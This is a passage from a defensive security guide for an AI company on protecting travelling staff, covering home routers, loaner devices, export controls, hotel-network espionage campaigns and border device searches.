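A maintained router is third. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an attacker who controls the router usually needs the victim to make a further mistake. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a campaign in which Russian attackers changed router settings so that connected devices looked up web addresses through servers under Russian control. These servers mostly gave correct answers, which let the attackers watch unnoticed. For selected targets, they gave a false address for services such as Microsoft's webmail. The browser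 then warned about a bad certificate, and anyone who clicked past the warning exposed their email. Microsoft dates the campaign to at least August 2025 and counts more than 200 affected organisations and 5,000 consumer devices.

The company can configure work laptops so that nobody can dismiss such a warning, and can send their address lookups through an encrypted connection to its own servers. The router's settings then matter much less. The router's owner should turn on automatic updates, change the administrator password, disable administration from the internet and replace the router when its maker stops supporting it. A company could supply and manage the router instead, but it might then be able to see which sites the researcher's family visits.

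A hacked router is weak evidence that its owner was the target. CISA reports that Russian military intelligence hosted phishing pages on compromised home and small-office devices to attack other people. Chinese groups route their traffic through home networks to blend in and get past location checks, according to The Hacker News. A login from a residential IP address in the researcher's city may therefore come from an attacker.

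The last measure is voluntary help for staff and the people they live with. The company can pay for a password manager, security keys and a yearly check of phones and routers. The scheme should cover relatives because APT5 used details about employees' children, which may come from a family member's public posts. It should also cover people who recently left the company, since APT5 wrote to former staff too.

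An outside provider should do this work and tell the company only how many people used it. Few people will bring in a private phone if they think their manager will hear what was on it. The provider must make one exception, for signs that company data is at risk, and staff should know about it beforehand.

### Limits on monitoring private devices

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced a dispute over tracking software on its employees' own computers. It had told the staff who tutor its chatbot Grok to install Hubstaff, a productivity tracker that records the websites people visit, among other things. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI sparks employee backlash over mandatory surveillance software* (2025) reports that the order covered personal devices as well as company laptops. xAI set a deadline of 11 July and later relaxed it, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI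 Company’s Employees Under Surveillance*. Both articles rely on reporting by Business Insider.

ITC.ua reports that one xAI employee announced on the company's internal Slack that they were leaving over Hubstaff, which they called "surveillance disguised as productivity". xAI offered staff the choice of putting a $50 monthly allowance towards a new device or creating a separate user account for work on their own computer. The company also said Hubstaff would not monitor anyone outside working hours.

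An employee would need two years to pay for a $1,200 laptop at $50 a month. A separate account keeps files apart in normal use, but a program with administrator rights can often read files in other accounts, and staff had no easy way to verify the promise about working hours. Issuing company computers would have settled most of the dispute. It would also have been better for security, because a productivity tracker doesn't make an infected home computer safe.

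The legal limits on monitoring depend on where the employee works. European Union data protection law requires an employer to have a clear purpose and a legal basis for monitoring, and to collect no more data than that purpose requires. Regulators seldom accept an employee's consent as the legal basis, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on an account he had opened for work. The company did not appear to have told him in advance how far its monitoring would go. An employee presumably has a stronger claim to privacy on a computer they own.

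American law gives employers more freedom, especially on their own equipment. But California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, requires employers to pay a reasonable share of the phone bill when staff have to make work calls on their own phones. Relying on personal phones therefore saves a company less money than it might expect.

A company rarely needs to look inside a private device to protect itself. If its servers refuse every device it doesn't manage, the company doesn't need to know what is on an employee's home computer. If it allows a managed work area on personal devices, the policy should list what the company collects, who can see it and when it is deleted.

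The policy should also rule out other uses of the records, such as performance reviews. AI companies have a further reason to reuse them, because recordings of people at work can serve as training data. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes a Meta program that records employees' mouse movements and other actions at work to help build AI agents. If staff suspect that a security tool on their phone feeds a similar program, they have a reason to refuse it or to keep a second phone that the company doesn't know about.

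## Planning a trip and issuing loaner devices

A company can't stop a customs officer abroad from taking a researcher's laptop into another room, so it makes its most useful decisions before she leaves. It has to judge how risky the trip is, decide whether she should go, limit what she can open from abroad and choose her devices. On riskier trips she takes a *loaner device* (often called a "burner" in the press), a phone or laptop that the company issues for one trip and wipes or retires afterwards.

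### Classifying the trip

The risk of a trip depends on the traveller and the event as well as the country. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mobile device guidance for high profile travellers* treats travel as high risk if the traveller's identity or occupation is well known, especially if the event is famous or the destination is risky. The Queensland Government's *Managing cyber risks in overseas travel factsheet* also counts privileged access to systems as a risk factor, so a little-known engineer who can change code near the weights would qualify for that reason alone.

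Publicity about a trip makes an attack easier to plan. A foreign intelligence service can learn months ahead from a conference programme which city a researcher will be in and when she will be on stage, with her hotel room empty. A destination belongs in a higher risk class if its law lets officials demand passwords or if its intelligence services have targeted the company's field before. A trip also calls for more caution if the researcher has relatives within the government's reach.

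An AI company could use three classes like these.

| Class | Typical trip | Devices | Access from abroad | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A private meeting in a country with no known interest in the company | Hardened everyday laptop and phone, without sensitive files | Email and ordinary documents | Manager |
| Raised | A country with some record of targeting visitors | Loaner laptop and phone | A temporary trip account | Manager and security team |
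| High | A country whose government wants the company's technology | Loaners that never connect to the company, or no devices | None | Senior executive, after a security review |

The destination sets the starting class. The trip moves up one class if the traveller has the most sensitive access or the organisers have announced her attendance.

### Why a friendly country can be risky

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the European Commission was issuing burner phones and basic laptops to some staff travelling to Washington. Four unnamed sources said the measures copied those used for trips to Ukraine and China. Officials also said the Commission had advised everyone travelling to the United States to turn off their phones at the border. The Irish Times republished the article as *EU issues US-bound staff with burner phones over spying fears* (2025).

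The next day, the Commission denied that it had recommended burner phones for American trips. But The Record's *EU confirms issuing ‘burner phones’ to top officials* reports that the Commission's spokesperson confirmed it had long given top officials such equipment occasionally, "anywhere in the world", depending on how confidential their information is. The spokesperson did not say whether the officials going to Washington had received any.

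Both accounts could be true if those officials got their devices under the general practice. The case is weak evidence of a special rule for the United States. But the practice the Commission confirmed also makes sense for AI companies, because it depends on what the traveller knows.

Allies also have reasons to spy on each other. Brussels and Washington were negotiating over tariffs at the time, and each would have gained from knowing the other's position. An allied government might want to know what an AI company's next model can do. Other countries' intelligence services also operate in friendly cities. For example, the Russian group APT29 included a copy of a London hotel's website in its 2026 campaign.

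### What organisations require for high-risk countries

The University of Texas at Austin has one of the strictest published policies, which covers travel to China, Iran, Russia, Cuba, Venezuela and North Korea. Staff may take no university-owned device there except a loaner laptop, and they may not access university systems from any device, even through forwarded email. If someone connects anyway, the university temporarily disables their account.

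Other universities are less strict about China. Northwestern University's *International Travel Standard for Technology and Endpoint Devices*, in force since 1 June 2026, strongly recommends taking a clean loaner to China but also allows a well-protected university laptop with access to less sensitive data. Its rules are stricter for Cuba than for China because it groups countries by the severity of American sanctions and export controls, so an AI company worried about theft should not copy that grouping.

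In July 2025 the investment company BlackRock reportedly told staff on business trips to China to use loaner phones and leave company laptops behind. The rule also barred remote access through a VPN, and staff on private trips there would lose access to the company network, according to The Standard's *BlackRock imposes restriction on use of company devices for China travel*. Business Today's *BlackRock bans company devices on China trips amid rising data security concerns* (2025) gives 16 July as the starting date. Both articles rely on a Bloomberg report about an internal memo, which Reuters could not immediately verify.

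Officials and executives who accompanied President Trump to Beijing in May 2026 left their usual devices behind, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Team Hit With 'Digital Blackout' During Tense China Showdown*, which relied on Fox News. Hindustan Times' *Trump's staff was forced to destroy phones before leaving China* reports that staff discarded their burner phones before boarding the plane home. After another summit in Shenzhen that November, journalists on Air Force One had to put phones they had used in China into signal-blocking bags (The Jerusalem Post's *Air Force One journalists required to surrender phones over espionage fears*). Pedersen's *Vilde tiltag* (2026) says the order also applied to White House employees. These precautions show that American officials take the danger seriously, but they are not evidence that anyone had hacked the phones.

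### Deciding who goes and what they can open

At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want a security review and senior approval before the most sensitive staff travel to risky events or risky countries.

The manager and the security team should decide together whether a researcher travels to present a paper, because the manager may want publicity for it and the security team may lose nothing by refusing. They should first ask whether a co-author with less sensitive access could give the talk, or whether the researcher could give it by video. The company should also promise an answer within a few days, or people will book flights before they ask.

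For an approved trip, the company should start with no access for the researcher and add only what the trip requires. Researchers tend to ask for everything they use at work. Many of these requests become unnecessary if a colleague takes over tasks such as watching an experiment or approving code changes.

UT Austin advises people travelling to most countries to leave sensitive data on university servers and open it remotely. An attacker who controls the laptop can still see data opened this way, so on high-risk trips it is safer to load a few harmless documents before departure and allow no connection.

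Suspending the traveller's normal account while she is away also helps to detect attacks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the account during the trip, so any attempt to log in is a clear warning sign.

The briefing should cover which devices to take, whom to call, and what to do if an official takes a device. It can also cover less obvious risks, such as pairing a phone with a hire car, which a traveller might do without thinking. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Enterprise mobility* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, rules out connecting phones to the infotainment system of a car that sends data to its manufacturer, and making sensitive calls in or near such a car.

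### How to build a loaner

The company should keep a pool of laptops and phones for travel only. The Australian Signals Directorate's travel guidance (2010, last updated March 2024) recommends recording each device's serial number and putting tamper seals on drive bays and ports. The serial number helps the company check that the same device came back. An intact seal is less conclusive, because a capable intelligence service may be able to replace a broken one.

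IT staff then install the operating system from a clean copy and apply every update. They must not restore the traveller's backup, because that could copy her messages, saved passwords and session tokens onto the loaner. The loaner also needs disk encryption and the same protections as her everyday devices, including allowlisting on the laptop and Lockdown Mode on an iPhone.

The next step is to create new accounts. The Australian security control *ISM-1554* requires new accounts as well as dedicated devices for travel to high-risk countries, even for staff who carry nothing classified. The trip account has its own email address, no administrator rights and access to one folder. The phone needs a new number and a new Apple or Google account. If the traveller signed in with her usual account, the phone would download her contacts, photos and perhaps her messages. Browser syncing and cloud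 backups stay off for the same reason.

She then chooses the documents for the trip. Presentations can contain speaker notes, hidden slides and comments from colleagues, so it is best to export them as PDF files and check that the PDFs leave this material out. The files should open without an internet connection.

The trip account gets its own physical security key, and the researcher's normal key stays in the office. A thief who takes the travel key can use it only for the trip account. She should carry the travel key on her person, because the Australian Signals Directorate warns against keeping login devices in the same bag as the laptop they unlock.

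All access needs an expiry date that the company's servers enforce. The account, its sessions and any VPN certificate should stop working on the evening she returns, even if nobody remembers to cancel them. Before she leaves, IT staff should confirm that the slides open offline and that the loaner can't reach the code repository.

### Loaner, everyday device or no device

A loaner is no harder to hack than a well-protected everyday laptop, but it holds much less data to steal. Using one also makes the company's network less likely to be infected later, provided that nobody connects the loaner to it on return. UT Austin warns that attackers may want what a traveller can access once she is home. It cites the US Chamber of Commerce, which learned from the FBI that attackers using servers in China had been stealing information for months from four of its Asia experts, who often travelled there.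 The university does not say whether the thefts began on a trip.

| Choice | What an attacker could get | Main drawback | When it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened everyday device | Its files, its open sessions and a way into the company after the trip | The company has to trust it again afterwards | Ordinary trips on which the researcher must do normal work |
| Loaner | Trip documents, trip email and nearby conversations | Preparation, and missing tools | Conferences, public talks and riskier countries |
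| No devices | Only what the traveller says or carries on paper | No maps, calls or payments by phone | Short visits with a trusted host |

The University of Colorado Boulder's *Recommendations for Data and Cyber Security* ranks leaving current devices at home, or taking a loaner, as the best choice. Travelling without any device can backfire if the researcher then checks her email on a hotel computer. A simple phone without apps is a compromise, and Northwestern University recommends one for its two riskier groups of countries. The phone's calls and texts are not end-to-end encrypted, so it is fine for telling a colleague about a late flight but not for discussing work.

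The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Device security for travel and telework abroad* accepts ordinary company devices if the organisation has judged the risk acceptable, applied the right controls and trained the traveller. It suggests travel devices for high-profile people and events, including global conferences. AI researchers often travel to conferences, so a company that follows this advice will need a large pool of travel devices.

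If no loaner is available, UT Austin suggests installing a new drive with a fresh operating system in the traveler's regular laptop and leaving the old drive on campus. This avoids taking old files on the trip, but many modern laptops don't have removable drives. It also doesn't protect against tampering with the rest of the laptop, which goes back into daily use afterwards.

### Export controls on devices and remote access

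American export controls cover software, technical data and remote access as well as equipment. Northwestern University warns that just logging in to one of its systems from a restricted country can trigger legal obligations. A researcher who travels without a laptop may still break the rules by opening an export-controlled file on a borrowed one.

The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Foreign Travel with Computers & Other Electronic Devices* advises that most university laptops with standard software need no export licence, though travellers should keep them under their control and bring them back within a year. Staff must ask first if they are going to an embargoed country or carrying controlled data, encryption software not sold to the public or unusually sophisticated hardware. A standard loaner would normally need no licence, but a prototype AI chip might.

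Louisiana Tech University describes two exceptions that can make a licence unnecessary. TMP covers work equipment taken abroad temporarily as a "tool of trade", and BAG covers a traveller's own belongings. The university says travellers must document the exception and keep the records for five years. Its advice on work laptops concerns fundamental research and excludes embargoed countries, so a company with unpublished training methods needs its own legal assessment. The University of Arizona requires travellers to highly sanctioned countries to take a clean laptop, and warns that even this probably needs a federal licence.

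Showing someone controlled technology can also count as an export. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. A researcher who shows a controlled document to a foreign colleague at a conference in Boston could therefore need a licence.

AI models make this harder because some of their answers may be controlled information, and nobody can classify an answer before the model writes it. Blocking access to internal models during a trip avoids the problem.

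Export rules can also change quickly, so export-control staff should check each trip again just before departure. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any country or release them to any foreign person. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, and the department lifted the requirement on 30 June. A company that had agreed on 1 June to let a traveller use either model abroad would have had to withdraw that access less than two weeks later.

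Some countries restrict importing or using encryption, and UT Austin lists China, Israel and Russia among them. If the traveller can't legally bring an encrypted laptop, she should take an unencrypted one with nothing confidential on it or leave the laptop at home.

### A five-day trip to Montreal

In a hypothetical example, a research engineer at a San Francisco company plans to speak at a conference in Montreal from Monday 8 to Friday 12 March 2027. A trip to Canada would normally be in the ordinary class, but the security team moves this one up to the raised class because she can change code that runs near the weights and the conference website names her as a speaker.

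She applies five weeks ahead. Universities ask for between two weeks' notice (Texas Woman's University's *Export Controls on Electronic Devices*) and 30 days' notice (Arkansas State University's *International Travel Data Security Procedure*). She collects the devices three business days before the flight, as Colorado State University's *International Travel Loaner Laptop Program* recommends, which leaves time to fix problems. The hours are estimates.

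| Date | Step | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | She submits the programme and a list of what she needs | 0.5 |
| Wednesday 3 February | Her manager and the security team classify and approve the trip | 1.5 |
| Friday 5 February | An export-control specialist checks the devices, slides and destination | 0.5 |
| Monday 1 March | IT staff build the laptop and phone and create the trip accounts | 3.5 |
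| Tuesday 2 March | She chooses her documents, and the security team checks and loads them | 2 |
| Wednesday 3 March | She collects the devices, tests them and attends the briefing | 2.5 |
| Friday 5 March | The specialist confirms that the export rules haven't changed | 0.5 |
| Monday 8 March | Her normal account closes and the trip account opens automatically | 0 |
| Friday 12 March | The trip account expires at midnight | 0 |
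| Monday 15 March | She returns the loaners without connecting them, and gets her normal account back | 1 |

The trip takes 12 staff hours in total, including her own. The company grants only some of her requests.

| What she asks for | Decision | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Slides and her published paper | Granted | PDF files on the laptop |
| Email | Partly granted | A trip mailbox that receives nothing from her usual one |
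| Video calls with her team | Partly granted | Travel plans and published work only |
| Company chat | Refused | Colleagues phone her if something is urgent |
| Code and experiment results | Refused | A colleague watches her running jobs |
| Internal AI models | Refused | None |
| Approving code that runs near the weights | Refused | A colleague takes over until 15 March |

If 50 people each made four such trips a year, the company would spend 2,400 staff hours on them, a little more than one full-time job. If each trip made a set of devices unavailable for three weeks, about 12 sets would be unavailable at any given time, on average. The company would need more than 12 sets, because many researchers go to the same few conferences.

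If the same conference were in China, the trip would be in the high class. The company would remove the trip account and might refuse to let her go because of her access to the code.

### How the plan fails

The night before her talk, the engineer notices that a chart is missing and signs in to her private cloud storage on the loaner to get a copy. An attacker who controls the laptop can then copy the session token along with her files. The company's expiry date doesn't apply to her private account, so the attacker may still be reading it months later. The company can block private cloud services on the loaner, but she also needs a colleague who will answer the phone at that hour and send her the chart.

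Forwarded email causes a similar leak. If she sets her usual mailbox to copy new messages to the trip account, a week of internal discussion arrives on a laptop meant to hold only slides. Suspending her normal account may not stop this, because some mail systems keep forwarding messages after the user can no longer log in. IT staff should check for forwarding rules before she leaves and block new ones.

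The researcher should not bring her usual phone as well, though she may be tempted to because it has her boarding pass, her bank's app and her family's messages. It also holds years of contacts and logged-in accounts, and if she carries both phones, anyone with access to the mobile network's records can see them moving together and work out who is using the loaner. The company should help her set up what she needs for the week on the loaner, give her family the new number and print the boarding pass. If her usual phone is a company one, its management software may show it connecting from Montreal, and the security team can call her in time to switch it off.

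## Hotel networks, unattended devices and border searches

A loaner laptop limits what a traveller can lose, but it doesn't keep attackers away. She still has to use networks that strangers run, leave it unattended during dinner and deal with border officers who may want to search it.

### How a hostile network attacks a guest

Anyone who controls a hotel's Wi-Fi equipment can send guests to fake websites, as Russian attackers did through hacked home routers. The hotel's internet provider can do the same to all of the provider's customers.

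Encryption limits what a false site can achieve. An encrypted website has to prove its identity with a certificate, and the browser accepts the certificate only if it traces back to one of the root certificates stored on the laptop. An impostor can't normally produce a certificate that does, so the browser shows a warning. The attacker can still block connections, usually see which sites the traveller visits, and alter unencrypted traffic. To do more, the attacker generally needs the traveller to click past the warning or install something.

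Many hotels show guests a login page, known as a captive portal, before letting them online. This gives an attacker a good opportunity to ask guests to click something, because they expect an interruption at that point and a VPN often can't connect until they get past the page.

Kaspersky Lab (2014) described a group, Darkhotel, that had spied on business travellers in luxury hotels for at least four years. The attackers waited for a guest to log in to the Wi-Fi with a room number and surname, then offered a fake update for a program such as Adobe Flash. The update installed a backdoor, through which they could add software that recorded typing and searched browsers for saved passwords. Their targets included senior research and development staff as well as chief executives. According to eWeek's *Cyber-Espionage Group Targets Executives on Hotel Networks*, the attackers appeared to know in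 advance when a target would arrive and in which room. They deleted their tools from the hotel's network afterwards, so anyone who inspected it later might have found nothing.

In *APT28 Targets Hospitality Sector, Presents Threat to Travelers*, Smith and Read attribute a 2017 campaign against hotels to the Russian group APT28 with moderate confidence. The attackers emailed malware to hotels in at least seven European countries and one Middle Eastern country, then looked for the machines that controlled guest Wi-Fi. On those machines they ran a tool that exploits an old Windows method of finding shared printers and folders. A laptop looking for one may send a request to the whole local network, and the tool responds as if it were the printer or folder. The laptop then sends its user's username and a scrambled form of the password, which the attackers can try to crack on their own computers.

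Smith and Read saw no theft of guests' passwords at those hotels. Their evidence of harm to a guest comes from a separate 2016 case, in which APT28 logged in to a traveller's computer 12 hours after it joined a hotel's Wi-Fi. The login came from the same part of the network, so the attackers' machine was probably in or near the hotel. The attackers then got into the victim's email and employer's network. Smith and Read could not confirm how the group got the password, though 12 hours would have been enough time to crack a weak one.

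### When the internet provider is hostile

Leaving the hotel's Wi-Fi doesn't help if the attacker controls the internet provider. Microsoft's *Frozen in transit* (2025) describes such a campaign against foreign embassies in Moscow, which had run since at least 2024. Microsoft calls the attackers Secret Blizzard, a group that the American government attributes to Russia's FSB. Microsoft thinks they probably used Russia's official interception system to get between the embassies and the internet.

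Windows checks whether it is online by requesting a Microsoft page over an unencrypted connection. The attackers intercepted this request and sent the browser to their own site. The site probably displayed a certificate error and prompted the user to download a program disguised as a Kaspersky antivirus installer. If the program started without administrator rights, it sent details of the laptop's network connections to the attackers, fetched and ran a script from them, and only then prompted the user for administrator rights. If the user agreed, it added two root certificates to the laptop and created a new administrator account with a password that never expired.

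The root certificates made the laptop trust certificates the attackers had created, so false sites no longer produced a warning and encryption no longer protected the traffic. Microsoft believes this let the attackers read most of the target's browsing, including some passwords and session tokens. Microsoft doesn't report how many embassies they got into.

The attack failed if nobody ran the installer, and application allowlisting should have blocked the installer. Removing administrator rights would have helped less, because the attackers' script would already have run by the time the researcher was unable to approve the request. That would still have kept the root certificates off her laptop. Microsoft could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown. Against a hostile provider, these laptop controls matter more than the traveller's ability to recognise a fake page, particularly late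 at night when she can't get online.

### VPNs and mobile data

A VPN sends all the laptop's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere. The hotel and its internet provider can see the tunnel and block it, but they can't read or change the traffic inside. Microsoft recommends that organisations in Moscow use a VPN or a satellite connection run by an operator the local government doesn't control.

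The laptop is most exposed before the VPN connects, so the company should set it to block all other traffic until then, with a brief exception for the hotel's login page. The company should also prevent the laptop from falling back to an ordinary connection when the VPN fails, since otherwise a hostile provider can remove the protection by blocking the VPN. On a high-risk trip, where the loaner laptop never connects to company systems, the VPN should connect to a separate server that has no route to them.

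A VPN doesn't help if malware is already on the laptop, because the malware reads data before the VPN encrypts it. A free VPN chosen at the airport may be worse than none, since its operator can see the traffic that the hotel otherwise would.

| Connection | Who can interfere with it | What the traveller gains | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel Wi-Fi | Hotel, intruders in its network, other guests, local provider | Often the only option for a laptop | All the attacks above |
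| Phone data with a local SIM | Local phone company and anyone with power over it | No hotel equipment, guests or captive portal | A hostile state can do what it did in Moscow |
| Phone data with a SIM from home | Local phone company to a lesser extent, and the home company | Traffic usually passes through the home company before it reaches the internet | The local company can locate the phone and block its data |

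Connecting a laptop through the phone would have avoided the Darkhotel attack and the APT28 attack on guests. It would have been much less reliable protection in Moscow, because Microsoft's warning there includes local telecommunications companies. A sensible rule is to use the phone's connection wherever possible and to run the VPN over it too.

Kaspersky Lab advises travellers to treat any software update as suspicious. This advice shouldn't stop them from fixing a serious flaw, since the updaters built into phones and laptops check the maker's signature before installing anything. Travellers can accept updates from the system's own settings and refuse any that a web page offers. Installing all available updates before departure usually leaves few to consider during the trip.

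An attacker may target hotel guests before they arrive. In the Poisoned Source campaign, a fake website for a London hotel attacked phones as soon as they opened it. Antoniuk reports that its likely targets were diplomats and other prominent guests.

### Ten minutes alone with a laptop

Little public evidence exists about hotel-room break-ins. eWeek mentions a report that Chinese agents put malware on DuPont executives' computers after getting into a hotel-room safe. Smith and Read cite several years of press reports that prominent guests in Russia and China can expect someone to enter their rooms and access their devices. Neither source explains how the intruders got past passwords or encryption, so the reports are better evidence that states want this access than of what they can do with it.

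The condition of the laptop matters a great deal.

| Condition | What an intruder might do in ten minutes | Best protection | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Copy files, use open sessions, install a program | Automatic locking after a minute or two, and allowlisting | Anything copied before the screen locks |
| Asleep and locked | Try to take the disk's key from memory or exploit a flaw in the lock screen | Shut it down | A skilled intruder with prepared equipment |
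| Off, with an encrypted disk | Copy the scrambled disk, change the startup software, hide a device inside | A start-up PIN, verified boot and tamper seals | Hidden hardware, or a camera that records the PIN |

Shutting down a Windows laptop may not fully protect its data. In a common configuration, the security chip releases the disk's key automatically at startup, provided the startup software hasn't changed. An intruder who turns the laptop on then reaches the lock screen with the key already in memory, much as if the laptop had been asleep. With a start-up PIN, the chip withholds the key until someone enters the PIN, and it limits the number of guesses. Macs with disk encryption turned on ask for a password before unlocking the disk.

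An intruder who can't read a laptop's disk may make two visits, the first to plant something that records the PIN, such as a tiny camera or a device in the keyboard, and the second to collect the PIN and use it. Security specialists call this an evil-maid attack. Verified boot can detect altered startup software but not a hidden camera. A traveller who suspects tampering should leave the laptop off and not type her PIN, because the intruder may be waiting to collect it.

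A researcher can suspect tampering only if she notices some sign of it. A seal with an irregular pattern, such as glitter set in varnish over a screw, is harder to reproduce than a printed sticker, and she can compare it with a photograph taken before departure. Seals don't show whether someone has attacked the device through a port.

The surest protection is to leave the device unattended for less time. Suppose a researcher leaves her laptop in her hotel room for two hours on each of five evenings. An intruder who needs ten minutes with it has ten hours in which to act. If she takes it with her on four of those evenings, the intruder has only two hours and may not know in advance which evening it will be. Leaving it with a colleague works too. A hotel safe mostly protects against opportunistic theft, because hotel staff can usually open it.

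### Hostile charging ports

A USB cable can carry data as well as power, so someone could in principle use an airport charging port to attack the phones plugged into it. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, some of which bypassed the prompt that asks the owner whether to trust a connected computer. But despite many official warnings, there is no well-documented public case of anyone infecting travellers' devices this way.

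The attack is also a poor way to spy on a particular person in a public place, because hundreds of strangers use the same port and the target may never use it. A port or charger in the target's hotel room would be more useful to a spy. The risk is probably small compared with that of hotel Wi-Fi, but travelers can easily avoid it by plugging their own charger into a wall socket.

### Border searches in the United States

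American customs officers can search the devices of anyone entering or leaving the country, including citizens. Their rules are in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's directive *Border Search of Electronic Devices*, in force since 1 January 2026. In a *basic search*, an officer looks through the device and needs no suspicion. In an *advanced search*, the officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the device's contents. That requires a senior supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of an offence or a national security concern. Using equipment only to get past a password doesn't make a search advanced.

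Officers may look only at what is on the device, and they must first make sure it is disconnected from networks. The search therefore covers downloaded email and saved files but not code on a company server. The directive is internal policy and gives travellers no rights they could enforce in court. Homeland Security Investigations agents, who may take over a device, follow separate rules.

These searches matter particularly to AI researchers because the directive lists theft of proprietary information and breaches of export controls among the offences that searches can uncover. An officer who finds an unpublished training method may ask why it is leaving the country. Officers must treat business information as confidential, but they can still read it. The agency can keep copies for 21 days while it decides whether it has grounds to retain them, and it can share retained copies with other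 authorities, including foreign police.

If a passcode prevents the search, officers may keep the device. They should normally return it within five days, but managers can extend that, and after 15 days can keep extending it by up to a week at a time. The traveller should get a receipt.

US border officers searched 55,318 devices in the 2025 fiscal year, 17.6 percent more than in 2024, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP increases searches of electronic devices at the border*. All but about 4,400 were basic searches. Reader Supported News' *CBP Searched a Record Number of Phones at the US Border*, which gives slightly different figures, reports that basic searches grew by 19 percent and advanced searches by 3 percent. There were over 419 million travellers that year, according to Steptoe's *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*, so officers carried out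 about one search for every 7,600 travellers.

That average is a poor guide to a particular researcher's risk, because officers don't choose people at random. A spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that officers consider travel history and law enforcement alerts, among other factors. Someone who often visits countries of interest to the American government may be much more likely to be searched.

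Courts disagree about how far these powers go. In *United States v. Alisigwe* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that officers need no suspicion to search a phone at the border. According to Mondaq's *Can They Search My Phone At The Airport?*, the ruling concerns searches by hand and leaves open whether forensic searches require suspicion. Seven federal appeals courts allow phone searches without a warrant, while two others require one in at least some circumstances, so the rules may depend on the airport. In August 2026 George Anibowei, an immigration lawyer whose phone officers have searched at least five times, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take up the issue.

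An officer's promise to leave an employer's data alone is hard to verify. Wilmer Chavarria, who runs a school district in Vermont, is suing over a search at Houston airport. His complaint alleges that agents pressured him into giving up his passwords and assured him they would not look at student records, then searched his devices out of his sight. If his account is right, he can't know what they opened.

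### Police and border powers in Britain and China

Refusing to hand over a passcode is riskier in Britain, where it can be a crime under Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000. Schedule 7 lets officers stop travellers at ports and airports without suspicion, question them for up to six hours about possible involvement in terrorism, and copy their devices. Schedule 3 to the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 gives similar powers to investigate hostile activity on behalf of a foreign state. Officers are more likely to use the 2019 Act on an AI researcher, for example if they think a foreign government has recruited her.

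Away from the border, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities demand a password by formal notice. Ignoring the notice can lead to two years in prison, or five in a national security case.

The mobile security company Lookout (2025) says that legislation introduced by China's Ministry of State Security in 2024 lets officers collect and analyse devices without a warrant. Lookout mentions anecdotal reports of this happening to business travellers but gives no count, so it isn't possible to calculate a rate like the American one.

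Lookout analysed Massistant, an Android app that Chinese police use to copy data from phones. Digital certificates in the app link it to Meiya Pico, a company with about 40 percent of the Chinese market for digital forensics. An officer must have physical access to the phone to install the app. It then works with software on the officer's computer to collect text messages, contacts, photos, sound recordings and location data, as well as messages from Signal and Telegram. It can also click through some of the phone's security prompts.

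Massistant is supposed to delete itself when the officer unplugs the phone, but this seems to fail sometimes, since people have posted on Chinese forums asking about an unfamiliar app that police had installed. Lookout found no sign that the app can send data after the phone is disconnected from the officer's computer, but its samples date from 2019 to early 2023, and current versions may do more. Lookout also reports that researchers have found other, hidden surveillance programs on phones that police had returned. Lookout sells protection against such tools, but it published identifying details of the Massistant files, so other researchers can check that part of its work.

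### What a locked phone still gives away

Forensic tools can often extract data without the owner's help. They may recover little useful data from a phone that nobody has unlocked since it restarted, because most of the encryption keys are not yet in memory. After the first unlock, many of those keys stay in memory even when the screen is locked, so a tool that exploits a flaw in the phone may copy messages and photos without the passcode.

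A traveller should therefore turn her phone off before she reaches passport control. It requires the passcode after a restart, so this also prevents anyone from unlocking it by holding it up to her face.

If the phone is in this safer state, the tool has to guess the passcode. Apple combines the passcode with a secret built into each device, so an attacker can't copy the data to a faster computer and guess there. Each guess takes about 80 milliseconds, so trying all one million six-digit codes would take about 22 hours. Six-character codes made of lowercase letters and digits have about 2.2 billion possibilities, and trying all of them would take 5.5 years.

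| Passcode, chosen at random | Possible codes | Time to try them all | Average time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 6 lowercase letters and digits | 2.2 billion | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 digits | 10 billion | 25 years | 13 years |
| 8 lowercase letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | About 7,150 years | About 3,600 years |

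Guessing is normally far slower than this, because an iPhone makes the user wait after several wrong codes. ElcomSoft's *The Evolution of iOS Passcode Security* reports that the latest waiting times include three and eight hours. ElcomSoft sells forensic tools, so it has reason to know how the delays behave. The table applies only when a tool can bypass these delays, as some have. MacRumors' *iPhone Cracking Methods Like GrayKey Box Can Guess a Six-Digit Password* (2018) gives the same average of 11 hours for six digits.

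If officers keep a phone for five days, a tool running at full speed could try 5.4 million codes. It would certainly find a six-digit code, but would have only about a one in 400 chance of finding a code of six random letters and digits. Attackers would find a birthday or a common word much sooner, since they try those first. Even a long passcode gives no protection against a camera above the queue that films the traveller entering it, or against an officer who can require the traveller to reveal it.

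### When an officer demands access

The company should decide before the trip how its traveller will respond if a border officer asks to search her devices, and give her the decision in writing. Otherwise she has to decide, while the officer waits, whether protecting trade secrets is worth missing her flight.

| Situation | Reasonable default | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A loaner that holds only approved trip files, in any country | Unlock it | Officers can read and perhaps copy the files |
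| A citizen returning to the United States with a device that holds sensitive work | Call the company's lawyer, and decline if the lawyer advises it | Officers may keep the device for days or weeks |
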